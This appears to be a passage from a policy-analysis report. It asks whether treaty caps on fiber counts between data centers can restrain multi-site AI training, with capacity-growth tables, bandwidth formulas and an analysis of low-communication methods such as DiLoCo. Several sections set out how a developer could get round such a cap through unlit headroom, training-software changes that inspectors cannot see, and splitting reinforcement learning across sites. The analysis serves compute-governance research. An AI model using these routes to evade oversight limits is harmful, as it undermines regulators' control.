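Forecasts for hollow-core fiber differ. Warwick (2026), in *UK university lab hails ‘first major development in optical fibre technology’*, reports from University College London that hollow-core fiber is set to play a dominant role in communications networks within five years. Saber and Jiang say it is "not yet mature" and expect networks to mix hollow and solid fiber for the foreseeable future. In 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a plan to install 15,000 km of the fiber within two years.

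The two forecasts are compatible if hollow-core fiber appears first on the routes where it helps most. Links between AI data centers are strong candidates, since their owners are rich, build new routes anyway and care about delay. Hollow-core fiber also doesn't have to cover a whole route. Saber and Jiang cite models in which ordinary fiber could replace a quarter to half of the hollow-core fiber on some routes with little loss of performance. "Dominant within five years" is much less plausible for networks as a whole, because most of the cable in the ground will still work and its owners have no urgent reason to replace it.

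Multi-core cable between data centers has a less certain future. Four-core fiber has smaller technical problems than hollow-core fiber, but demand for multi-core cable on land is weak. A cap on the number of strands would be one of the few things likely to increase that demand.

Digging costs would not stop a large AI company from replacing a cable. At Epoch AI's estimate of $53,000 per kilometer, burying a new one from Wisconsin to Atlanta would cost about $58 million, excluding the fiber, which is far less than the cost of the data centers it would connect. Where a duct has room, crews can pull the new cable through without digging. But replacing a long cable takes permits, crews along the route and months of work, whereas a company can change transceivers indoors in an afternoon. A regulator would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the new cable before it carried any traffic.

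## How fast the capacity of a fixed set of fibers grows

Between 2010 and 2024, the capacity of the best C-band equipment on sale rose fourfold, from 9.6 to 38.4 Tb/s per fiber. This is growth of about 10% a year, so the traffic that a fiber cap permits doubled every seven years. Filling the L band as well by 2024 brought capacity to 76.8 Tb/s, eight times the 2010 figure, which is growth of 16% a year, or a doubling in under five years.

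The conversion takes two formulas. If capacity rises from $C_0$ to $C_1$ in $t$ years, the yearly growth rate $g$ and the doubling time $T$ are

$$g = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)^{1/t} - 1, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The exact dates make little difference to the growth rate. In June 2010, Alcatel-Lucent (2010) announced the first commercial system to put 100 Gb/s on a single carrier, and Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s equipment went on sale at the end of September 2024. The Alcatel-Lucent system had room for only 88 wavelengths, or 8.8 Tb/s, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Alcatel Lucent Takes Coherent 100G to Market* (2010). Measured from that capacity, growth was closer to 11% a year. The count could also start in late 2009, when Gazettabyte reports that Verizon deployed a 100 Gb/s Nortel system between Paris and Frankfurt that used two 50 Gb/s carriers in each 50 GHz channel. Counting from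 that system, and assuming 96 channels, growth was just under 10% a year.

### Other starting points

The choice of era matters far more. According to Acacia's *Fiber Capacity Mining, Then and Now* (2019), typical systems carried eight wavelengths of 2.5 Gb/s in 1995 and forty of 10 Gb/s in 1999.

| Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: 0.02 Tb/s | 2024: 38.4 Tb/s | 30% | 2.7 years |
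| 1999: 0.4 Tb/s | 2024: 38.4 Tb/s | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 2010: 9.6 Tb/s | 2024: 38.4 Tb/s | 10% | 7 years |
| 2010: 9.6 Tb/s | 2024: 76.8 Tb/s, with the L band | 16% | 4.7 years |
| 2020: 25.6 Tb/s (400ZR) | 2026: 25.6 Tb/s (1600ZR) | 0% | None |

The high rates in the first two rows come mostly from the years before 2010, when engineers were still filling empty spectrum and encoding only one bit per symbol. A link with modern equipment can't repeat the gains from filling that spectrum and moving beyond one bit per symbol.

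An operator can also add the L band only once, so the 16% rate describes an operator who moved from one band to two during the period. Once both bands are full, growth falls back to whatever better transceivers can provide. Lucent was already selling an L-band amplifier around 2000, and Laser Focus World's *Lucent unveils ultra-high-capacity DWDM system* describes a customer's system that could go from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s per fiber without interrupting service.

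Standard pluggable modules have added nothing to the capacity of a full fiber since the 400ZR agreement of 2020, or at most 3 to 4% a year if 1600ZR channels turn out as narrow as physics allows. But the move to 400ZR itself raised capacity eightfold. IEEE ComSoc's *NeoPhotonics demonstrates 90 km 400ZR transmission in 75 GHz DWDM channels* compares 400ZR with the 100 Gb/s direct-detection modules then in use between data centers, which carried 3.2 Tb/s per fiber. Growth up to 2026 is 41% a year when counted from just before that increase, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the starting date.

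### Growth at a fixed distance

The catalog figures also don't separate capacity from reach. In March 2016, Nokia (2016) announced equipment that could carry more than 70 Tb/s on one fiber. Half of this, 35 Tb/s, was in the C band, close to Ciena's 38.4 Tb/s of 2024. But Nokia's fastest wavelengths reached only 100 to 150 km, according to Gazettabyte's *Nokia’s PSE-2s delivers 400 gigabit on a wavelength*, whereas Ciena's crossed 470 km in its first trial. For two data centers 100 km apart, the C-band capacity these two companies offered rose by only a tenth in eight and a half years. Huawei's 56 Tb/s in 2021 suggests that such short links have more to gain, though that was a trial and used slightly more spectrum.

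Capacity started lower at longer distances. Peter Winzer, then an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote in *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015) that systems on sale in 2013 could carry close to 20 Tb/s over about 1,000 km. China Mobile's recent trial at 960 km used wavelengths so wide that the C band could hold at most 32 Tb/s. Growth from 20 to 32 Tb/s over thirteen years is less than 4% a year, a rate that doubles capacity in nineteen years. Filling the L band as well would raise the maximum to 64 Tb/s and the growth rate to about 9% a year.

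So 10% a year fairly summarizes what manufacturers achieved in the C band after 2010, but it is probably too high as a forecast of what new transceivers alone will add on any one route. The 16% figure is better used for planning on lines that have not yet added the L band.

### When more capacity weakens a cap

A cap can permit more traffic every year and still become harder to live with, if the activity it restrains needs more bandwidth even faster. Erosion is therefore best measured with a ratio. Let $D$ be the bandwidth that joint training needs in order to run without serious delay, and $C$ the potential capacity of the permitted fibers. If need grows at a rate $d$ and capacity at a rate $g$, then after $t$ years

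$$R(t) = \frac{D(t)}{C(t)} = R_0\left(\frac{1+d}{1+g}\right)^t$$

where $R_0$ is the ratio on the first day. The cap restrains training while $R$ is above 1. It erodes if $R$ falls and tightens if $R$ rises. When capacity grows faster than need, the cap stops restraining training after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln R_0}{\ln(1+g) - \ln(1+d)}$$

A cap that initially permits a quarter of the bandwidth needed ($R_0 = 4$) lasts fourteen years if need stays constant and capacity grows 10% a year, or a little over nine years if capacity grows 16% a year. If better training methods reduce the need by 10% a year, the cap lasts about seven years at the lower growth rate and five and a half at the higher one.

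The result reverses if need grows faster than capacity. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, forecasts that the international bandwidth in use will grow 24% a year from 2025 to 2035. Most of that traffic is unrelated to training, but as an illustration, if need grew 24% a year and capacity grew 16%, $R$ would rise 7% a year. A cap that initially allowed a quarter of the needed traffic would allow about an eighth of it ten years later, even though the same fibers could carry more than four times as much.

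A regulator therefore can't work out how long a cap will last from the growth of capacity alone. For the cap to stay as restrictive, the need for capacity has to grow at least as fast as capacity does.

### Cables on the seabed

Undersea cables provide a cleaner test of that growth than product catalogs do. Once a cable is laid, the number of fibers is fixed, and so are the amplifiers, which sit in sealed housings on the seabed. The owner can replace only the terminals on land, so any later rise in capacity comes from better terminals, which a fiber cap would not control.

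Southern Cross, a network linking Australia and New Zealand with the United States, has the longest record. Its two original cables opened in 2000 with 120 Gb/s each. By July 2013, after an upgrade to 100 Gb/s wavelengths, their potential capacity was 12 Tb/s, according to The Register's *Southern Cross completes cable upgrade to 100 Gbps* (2013). In January 2025, Southern Cross (2025) announced that Ciena's newest transceivers would raise capacity to more than 100 times the original design potential, on infrastructure designed for 2.5 Gb/s wavelengths.

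A hundred times 240 Gb/s is 24 Tb/s. The company puts its whole network at over 100 Tb/s, and a third cable that opened in 2022 accounts for about 72 of that, which leaves a similar figure of some 28 Tb/s for the older pair. A hundredfold increase over the full 24 years averages 21% a year, but nearly all of the growth came early.

| Cable | Earlier capacity | Later capacity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
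| Southern Cross, first two cables | 0.24 Tb/s (2000) | 12 Tb/s (2013) | 36% |
| Southern Cross, same cables | 12 Tb/s (2013) | 24–28 Tb/s (2025) | 6–8% |
| Australia–Japan Cable | 0.64 Tb/s (2001) | Over 4 Tb/s (2013) | 16% or more |
| TAT-14, across the Atlantic | 1.87 Tb/s (2001) | 9.38 Tb/s (2015) | 12% |
| FARICE-1, Iceland to Scotland | 0.72 Tb/s (2004) | 11 Tb/s (2013) | 35% |
| MAREA, per fiber pair | 26.2 Tb/s (2018) | 30 Tb/s (2021) | 5% |

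The rates before 2015 range from 12% to 36%, and all of them include the switch to coherent transceivers, which could recover signals that the older terminals could not. The two later rates are much lower.

The MAREA cable, which runs 6,600 km from Virginia to Spain, is the best guide to a new link because it entered service in 2018, when coherent equipment was already mature. Its designers expected 20 Tb/s per fiber pair, but a trial reached 26.2 Tb/s in the first year, so comparing later upgrades with the design figure makes them look larger than they were. Data Center Dynamics reports that the equipment maker Infinera later achieved 28 Tb/s in a deployable form and a record 30 Tb/s, which Optica says was presented in June 2021.

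Ciena's newest chip carries far more data per wavelength than the 2021 trial did (1.3 Tb/s, up from 0.7), but the fiber's total capacity is about the same. In a trial on MAREA, the chip reached 7.0 bit/s/Hz, according to Converge Digest, compared with 6.21 in 2018. In the same spectrum as the 2018 trial, that would give about 29.5 Tb/s, no more than the 2021 record.

The capacity of links on land should grow somewhat faster than that of seabed cables, because land links are much shorter and their owners can add the L band. The seabed growth rate is therefore roughly a lower bound for links on land.

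Terrestrial cases in which the fiber is known to have stayed the same are harder to find. Converge Digest's *Viettel Tests 1.6 Tips Single Channel with Ciena’s WaveLogic 6* reports that the Vietnamese operator Viettel raised the capacity of its national backbone from 4 to 25.2 Tb/s with wavelengths of 600 Gb/s. Forty-two such wavelengths make 25.2 Tb/s and would fit in one fiber's C band, so the upgrade could have used the same fibers. But the article doesn't date the 4 Tb/s figure or confirm that the fibers stayed the same. A sixfold rise is 45% a year over five years but 20% over ten, so an annual growth rate can't be calculated from this case.

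*The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, by Alferness, gives better evidence that land networks behave like seabed ones. Operators upgraded properly designed networks from 10 to 40 and then 100 Gb/s per wavelength by changing only the transmitters and receivers at the ends. With the same number of wavelengths, this increases capacity tenfold without replacing any fiber or amplifiers.

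### Growth in steps

A fiber's capacity stays flat until the owner changes the equipment, then jumps, rather than growing by 10% every year. One upgrade doubled the capacity of a cable between Japan and the United States to 7.4 Tb/s per fiber pair, according to Lightwave's *Unity Submarine Cable System doubles capacity via Infinera’s ICE6 800G*. A similar upgrade would more than double the capacity of the Asia-Africa-Europe-1 cable, to over 100 Tb/s, according to Ocean News' *Asia-Africa-Europe-1 Consortium Upgrades with Infinera’s ICE6 Solution*.

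The size of a link's next capacity increase depends on the age of its equipment. A link that still uses full sets of 100 Gb/s wavelengths could go from 9.6 to 38.4 Tb/s per fiber in one project, or to 76.8 Tb/s if the project included the L band. At the average rate of 10%, treaty reviewers would expect a 64% increase after five years. They might instead find no change, and then an eightfold rise a few months later. A link that already has the newest equipment in both bands might go a decade without a comparable jump.

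Automatic adjustments to the cap would fit this pattern badly. Suppose a treaty cut the permitted number of fibers by 10% a year to offset better equipment. A company with new equipment would lose capacity every year, while a company that had delayed its upgrade could make up for several years of cuts at once by upgrading.

### Headroom on the first day

Owners rarely use all the capacity their equipment allows. In July 2013, Southern Cross had lit 2.6 Tb/s of its potential 12 Tb/s. An upgrade described in *Southern Cross Cable upgrade to add 1 Tbps of capacity* (Bushell-Embling, 2014) was to raise lit capacity to 3.6 Tb/s. According to *Southern Cross adds capacity, enhances packet transport* (Lightwave, 2016), lit capacity had reached 5.8 Tb/s by January 2016, still less than half of the 2013 potential.

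Lit capacity grew by 39% a year over that period. The company's marketing director had put demand growth in Australia and New Zealand at 35 to 40%, so the owner was evidently buying equipment to match its customers' traffic. While headroom remains, lit capacity can grow as fast as the owner is willing to pay for, and the 10% growth in the best technology does not limit it.

Suppose a regulator had measured the traffic on these cables in July 2013 and fixed the number of fibers, believing that this would hold traffic near its current level. The owner could have increased it 4.6-fold without waiting for any new invention. The headroom can be expressed in years of technical progress:

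$$\text{years of growth} = \frac{\ln(\text{potential}/\text{lit})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 10% growth a year, capacity takes about fifteen years to rise by a factor of 4.6. Other cables had similar amounts of unlit capacity in reserve. A third of TAT-14's potential capacity was lit by 2015, and less than a tenth of the Australia–Japan Cable's was lit by 2013. The WhiteFiber link between two AI data centers is in the same broad range, with a potential capacity at least twice, and perhaps six times, its lit capacity.

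A cap should therefore start from potential capacity, but that figure is also an estimate. iTnews' *Southern Cross eyes 6 Tbps capacity* reports that the company first expected a planned move to 40 Gb/s wavelengths to allow 4.8 Tb/s, then raised its estimate to at least 6 Tb/s before choosing a supplier. The 100 Gb/s generation soon doubled that. A drafter who relied on the first estimate would have started from a figure that the company raised by at least a quarter before the work began. The owner of a capped link would also have a reason to keep its estimates low.

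### Long-run studies and failed forecasts

Published histories agree that growth has slowed, though their averages differ widely. Alferness puts growth at about a hundredfold per decade over thirty years, or 58% a year. According to Winzer's later review of fiber systems, commercial capacity doubled every year for about five years in the late 1990s. PIC Magazine contrasts that boom with growth of about 20% a year over the following decade or so, and warns that even this might not last. The rate since 2010 has indeed been lower, at 10% a year.

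Growth rates in manufacturers' summaries need checking. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* equates a rise of more than a hundredfold in two decades with growth of 40% a year. A hundredfold rise over twenty years is 26% a year, and 40% a year would have produced a rise of more than 800-fold. Over a ten-year treaty, the traffic permitted under a fiber-based cap would grow 29-fold at 40% a year, 10-fold at 26%, and 2.7-fold at the rate C-band capacity has grown since 2010.

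In 2015, Winzer expected leading operators to want more than 75 Tb/s per fiber over 1,000 km by 2016, 2018 or 2021, depending on whether traffic grew by 60, 30 or 20% a year. He considered such a system fundamentally impossible because of the Shannon limit. He was right about the C band, and even both commercial bands together fall short of 75 Tb/s at that distance. NTT's laboratory system exceeded it by using 27 THz of spectrum.

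Around 2013, when large systems carried about 10 Tb/s, Alferness expected a need for 1,000 Tb/s within eight to ten years, though his own estimate that demand would grow tenfold in a decade implies only 100 Tb/s. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (Winzer and Neilson, 2017) predicted a need for 1,000 Tb/s systems and 10 Tb/s interfaces by 2024. The best equipment that went on sale in 2024 offered 76.8 Tb/s per fiber and 1.6 Tb/s per wavelength.

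Operators could use more fibers, so networks did not collapse. Winzer and Neilson had proposed parallel light paths as the remedy. Optics and Photonics News describes Google's 2021 Dunant cable as a change of strategy for undersea cables. Dunant has twelve fiber pairs, compared with MAREA's eight, and a total capacity of 250 Tb/s. Each pair carries about 21 Tb/s, hardly more than MAREA's pairs were originally designed to carry, so the extra capacity came from the number of pairs.

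A fiber cap would rule out this option. Winzer and Neilson estimated that transport networks could fall behind requirements by a factor of about four every five years. If the gap grew at the same rate on a capped link, the ratio $R$ would rise by 32% a year and the cap would quickly become more restrictive. However, their estimate is for general network traffic, and training traffic depends on different factors, including methods designed to send less data.

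### Shortages in 2026

Optical transport equipment is scarce. According to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro Group in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*, worldwide sales of this equipment rose 24% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and sales to North American cloud companies rose 75%. Dell'Oro's Jimmy Yu believes the North American figure would have passed 100% if suppliers had been able to deliver. Some manufacturers are quoting delivery dates in 2028. Another research firm, LightCounting, found that cloud companies were expanding from two or three suppliers of optical components to as many as seven.

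A shortage delays lit capacity but doesn't change potential capacity. If it postponed every upgrade by two years, a cap would hold back about 22% of growth at the 10% rate, or 35% at the 16% rate. That is small compared with a first-day headroom of three or four times. The delayed orders would eventually arrive, and several links might then be upgraded at about the same time.

Even a two-year delay is unlikely on a capped link. A company needs 576 transceivers to fill the C and L bands on twelve strands with 1.6 Tb/s wavelengths, or 48 at each end of each of the six pairs. The industry ships hundreds of thousands of 400 Gb/s modules a year. The fastest models are scarcer, but total shipments of coherent wavelengths grew by nearly 70% in the year to the third quarter. IEEE ComSoc expects large cloud companies to secure supplies years ahead while ordinary telecom operators wait. Those cloud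 companies are the most likely to own a capped link, and they could install the first transceivers they receive there, because on other routes they can use slower modules and more fiber.

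## How many fibers a training run across several sites needs

Training a very large model across distant sites with ordinary methods could take more than a hundred fiber pairs per link, while newer methods might need only one. How much a fiber cap restricts training therefore depends far more on the training method than on the transceivers.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

The 23 data centers in Epoch AI's hypothetical training run are near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, and the 4,800 km of fiber connects them in a ring. Together, the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs, the chips that do the training. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in about 100 days.

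The time between updates depends on batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy helps little. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, extrapolating from published experiments. Training then takes about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second.

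To synchronize, the sites pass pieces of their gradients around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own contribution until all of them have the total. Every link ends up carrying about one full set of gradients each way, whether the ring has ten sites or fifty. The bandwidth each link needs is therefore

$$D = \frac{P\,b}{f\,T - L}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits sent for each, $T$ is the computing time per update, $f$ is the fraction of that time allowed for synchronization, and $L$ is the time light takes to travel around the ring. With 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a set of gradients is 1,152 terabits. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go around, so $D$ is 5.3 Pb/s. Epoch AI uses 6 Pb/s, at which a synchronization takes about 0.22 seconds.

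Epoch AI's figure of about 120 fiber pairs assumes 51.2 Tb/s per pair. The table repeats the calculation for other equipment. The last two columns give the delay under a cap if the chips are idle during every synchronization.

| Capacity per pair | Pairs needed for 6 Pb/s | Days added to a 100-day run, cap of 100 pairs | Days added, cap of 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 Tb/s | 625 | 26 | 250 |
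| 25.6 Tb/s | 235 | 10 | 94 |
| 38.4 Tb/s | 157 | 7 | 63 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 118 | 5 | 47 |
| 76.8 Tb/s | 79 | 4 | 32 |

A cap of 100 pairs allows less than 6 Pb/s in every row except the last, but with recent equipment it lengthens the run by only about a week. A cap of 10 pairs falls short in every row, but better equipment shortens the run under that cap from 350 days to 132, and a developer might well accept an extra month.

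### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is that the chips wait while the sites exchange gradients. Epoch AI calls this pessimistic, because a site can start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while it is still computing those for the earlier ones. Computing gradients takes about two thirds of each step, or 3.2 seconds here. If the sites could spread the transfer evenly over that time, they would need only 360 Tb/s, which ten fiber pairs at 38.4 Tb/s each could carry. This is an ideal case, since the gradients for the first layers become available only at the end. The real requirement is between 360 Tb/s and 6 Pb/s, so a cap of ten pairs might delay the run by anything from almost no time to two months, depending on how well the developer's engineers overlap communication with computation.

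Model size matters almost as much. Epoch AI's model is 36 times as large as Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters and was the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. With the same timing, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs only 167 Tb/s, or four pairs at 51.2 Tb/s, so a cap of ten pairs would not restrain that run. Sending each gradient in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the required bandwidth.

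Cost matters much less. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the cable and $120 million for switches. Its itemized costs leave out the roughly 350,000 coherent transceivers the network would need, which would add $1.8 billion at an assumed $5,000 each. They also leave out the amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to cost at most $4.8 million. That looks far too low, because 120 fiber pairs with huts every 80 km or so would need about 11,000 amplifiers, leaving less than $450 for each. But even a network costing several billion dollars would be cheap beside the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centers and the $150 billion for the servers.

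These prices also explain why companies build so much bandwidth. A 5% slowdown wastes 5% of $240 billion in buildings and servers, or $12 billion. If only 9.6 Tb/s equipment were available, the glass for 625 pairs instead of 120 would cost only about $140 million more over the whole ring. Without a cap, it makes sense to install fiber until communication causes almost no delay, so a real link can have far more bandwidth than the training needs.

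### What companies are building

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), about the network for the company's 1-gigawatt AI cluster, gives 16 to 48 Pb/s as an example of the capacity between two regions. That is roughly three to eight times the bandwidth of a link in Epoch AI's ring. Meta doesn't give the number of fibers, but this capacity would take 209 to 625 pairs at 76.8 Tb/s per pair, or 625 to 1,875 pairs with standard modules in the C band alone. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the link between one pair of AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone that the company had built over the previous ten years.

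Equipment makers report similar demand. Gage, of Ciena, writes that customers want "tens of Pb/s" between sites, over tens of thousands of connections. The cables now being laid can carry that much. With both bands full, a 288-pair cable could carry 22 Pb/s each way, and a 3,456-pair cable 265 Pb/s.

Demand has exceeded at least one well-informed forecast. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) predicted about 5 Pb/s between campuses in the same region and 1 Pb/s between regions in the near future. Meta's figure, published 17 months later, is several times higher.

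Microsoft says it added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. A fiber mile is normally one mile of one strand. By that measure, the new fiber would make about 85 pairs if all of it ran the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft spread it over a national network and also had older fiber to use, so the total can't be used to work out the size of any one link. Still, it suggests that long routes have far fewer pairs than short ones.

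Companies use fiber freely on short routes. ZenML's *Scaling network infrastructure to support AI workload growth at hyperscale*, a third-party summary of Meta's account, describes hundreds of thousands of fiber pairs on links of 3 to 10 km, with one connection per pair, compared with 64 per pair beyond 10 km. Patel and colleagues likewise found that large cloud companies often install more fiber than they need over short distances, because the extra fiber saves space and avoids complicated equipment.

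A regulator could easily overestimate how much a fiber cap would restrict such a link. Suppose 640 pairs connect two neighboring sites and each carries a single 800 Gb/s signal. A cap of ten pairs would cut the number of pairs by 98%, but the owner could still carry all the traffic, because 64 signals fit on one pair with multiplexers and transceivers that are already on sale.

On long routes, companies are adding fibers as well as faster optics. Nokia now sells amplifiers that serve 160 fiber pairs from a single rack, eight times as many as other current designs. Under a cap, the number of fibers would stop growing and only the optics would improve. A cap of 100 pairs would hold a 48 Pb/s link to 7.7 Pb/s with today's best equipment. At 10% annual growth in capacity per fiber, the capped link would need about 19 years to reach 48 Pb/s. A fiber cap would therefore keep links far below what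 companies choose to build for a long time, but it would restrain training only if training needs that much bandwidth.

### Larger models and faster chips

Larger models need more bandwidth because they have more gradients to exchange. Faster chips also need more, because they finish each step sooner. If chips twice as fast cut Epoch AI's step to 2.4 seconds, the bandwidth needed would rise from 5.3 to 12 Pb/s. It would more than double because light would still take 24 milliseconds to go around the ring.

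Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) contains a rule for combining these effects. Suppose a developer makes a model $n$ times as large and, following common practice, trains it on $n$ times as much data. The computing work grows by $n^2$, so finishing in the same time takes a cluster $n^2$ times as fast. The batch grows by about $n^{0.3}$. The time per step changes by

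$$\frac{n \times n^{0.3}}{n^2} = n^{-0.7}$$

Each step therefore involves $n$ times as many gradients in $n^{-0.7}$ times as long, so the bandwidth needed grows by a factor of about $n^{1.7}$. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If all of that growth went into larger models trained this way, $n$ would be 2.2 each year and the bandwidth needed would almost quadruple annually.

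That estimate is high, since developers also spend computing power on other things, such as reinforcement learning. But the capacity of a fixed set of fibers grows only 10% to 16% a year, so the need for capacity could grow much more slowly than estimated and still outpace it. If training methods stayed the same, a fiber cap would become more restrictive over time.

### How low-communication training works

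DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone for many steps instead of exchanging gradients after every one. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site starts from the same model and takes $H$ steps on its own share of the data. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

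$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of sites, $\theta_{\text{start}}$ is the shared starting model and $\theta_m$ is the model at site $m$ after its $H$ steps. The average acts like a gradient for one larger update to the shared model. This update has momentum, so it also carries forward part of the previous updates. The researchers found that this works much better than simply averaging the models. Every site then starts again from the updated model.

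Sites exchange data once every $H$ steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of $H$. The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 40 minutes to complete 500 training steps. If the sites exchanged data only once every 500 steps, one fiber pair at 38.4 Tb/s could carry the whole exchange in 30 seconds, which would lengthen training by just over 1%. With ordinary data parallelism, the same pair would need 30 seconds after every 4.8-second step.

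A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also removes the bursts by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging one at a time while the chips keep working. If the 72-trillion-parameter model exchanged one of 24 fragments at each step, the links would carry a steady 10 Tb/s, 1/600 of the 6 Pb/s in the original estimate. The required bandwidth would fall by a factor of 24 because each step sends only one fragment, and by another factor of 25 because the transfer is spread over the whole step instead of 1/25 of it.

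### Results so far

The strongest recent evidence comes from an April 2026 Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, in which each group of chips runs at its own pace. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends back the result, so one slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates eight data centers training a 5-billion-parameter model, with one second of computing per step. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gb/s, a 60-fold reduction. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 lowered that to 0.84 Gb/s, a reduction of about 240-fold overall.

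The team also trained real models both ways and compared their average scores on text and image tests.

| Model and training data | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: ordinary | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
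| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are nearly identical. The image scores are lower in two cases, higher in one and the same in the fourth, so there is no consistent loss with eight groups. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on relatively little data kept its text score, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Compressing the data sent to 4 bits per value made almost no difference, but compressing it to 2 bits raised the model's error by 32%.

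Google also tested the method across four American regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. Still, the run used so little bandwidth that one 800 Gb/s wavelength could carry at least 160 like it.

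The method may do some harm even when test scores are similar. Epoch AI cites experiments from 2025 in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. A loss of that size can be hard to see in average test scores, which also vary by chance. If the same trend continued to 23 sites, the factor would be about 1.8, and a 100-day run would need about 80 more days to make up for it. That is longer than the 63 days that a cap of ten pairs would add to an ordinary run with 38.4 Tb/s per pair. A developer might therefore do better with ordinary training at ten pairs, but would do much better with DiLoCo at one pair. The newer results suggest that the loss has shrunk, though nobody has published a comparison near 72 trillion parameters.

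Low-communication runs over the internet are also still small. According to Epoch AI, the largest by the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional runs. INTELLECT-1, one of these low-communication runs, trained a 10-billion-parameter model at sites that alternated between working independently for 38 minutes and synchronizing for 7. Epoch AI thinks that far larger runs are technically feasible and that the main obstacle is gathering enough chips. A company that already owns several large data centers doesn't have that problem.

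### One change of method against decades of better optics

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo in July 2026 on four GPUs in two machines, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the machines fell about 100-fold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Four GPUs are a very small cluster, but the reduction is within the range of Google's simulations.

Cutting the need 100-fold has the same effect on a cap as multiplying the capacity of the fibers by 100, which takes

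$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ doublings}$$

At five to seven years per doubling, that is 33 to 46 years of progress in optics. A developer can cut the number of fibers it needs by the same factor by changing its training software, which adds no new cable or transceivers for an inspector to find.

A cap can't easily allow for this in advance. To restrain a run like Epoch AI's after a 100-fold reduction, the cap would have to be below 60 Tb/s. One fiber pair with both bands full carries 76.8 Tb/s, so a regulator counting fibers would have to ban the link.

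If the need for bandwidth really quadrupled every year, it would cancel a 100-fold saving in about three and a half years. But the saving applies to large models as well as small ones, and the 10 Tb/s figure is already for a model 36 times the size of Behemoth. Developers could also lengthen the interval between exchanges from 24 steps toward 500 if quality held up.

Most developers have had no pressing reason to switch. Nokia reports that the vast majority of large language models now in use were trained synchronously, with all the chips waiting for one another. A fiber cap would give developers a reason to switch, but they may also do so for reliability. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could drop broken chips and continue, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups.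 The need for bandwidth could therefore fall before any cap takes effect.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now spend much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which often needs less bandwidth between sites. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The copies of the model that produce the attempts are running inference, so they don't exchange gradients. They only need to receive an updated model from time to time and send back text and scores.

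The updates don't have to arrive immediately. Epoch AI explains that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts often come from a version of the model two to five steps old, so sites can receive the next version while their chips keep working. INTELLECT-2, a run of this kind on a 32-billion-parameter model, ran on more than 800 machines and used four times as much computing power to produce attempts as to train on them.

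A company could therefore keep the gradient exchange inside one data center and produce the attempts in others. Sending all 72 trillion parameters of Epoch AI's model to another site every ten minutes would take 1.9 Tb/s, a small part of one fiber pair's capacity. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that even limits much tighter than a fiber cap may not constrain reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would also be a particular problem for an agreement that allows inference but bans joint training, because most of the work at the second site would be inference.

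## Writing the cap in bits per second

A link cap of 500 Tb/s stays at 500 Tb/s when transceivers improve, so a limit in bits per second avoids the erosion that better optics cause. Drafters could write such a limit in two ways. A direct cap limits the bit rate of the link, and inspectors check it by measuring traffic or examining equipment. An indexed fiber cap keeps the count of fibers but lowers the permitted number as each fiber's capacity rises:

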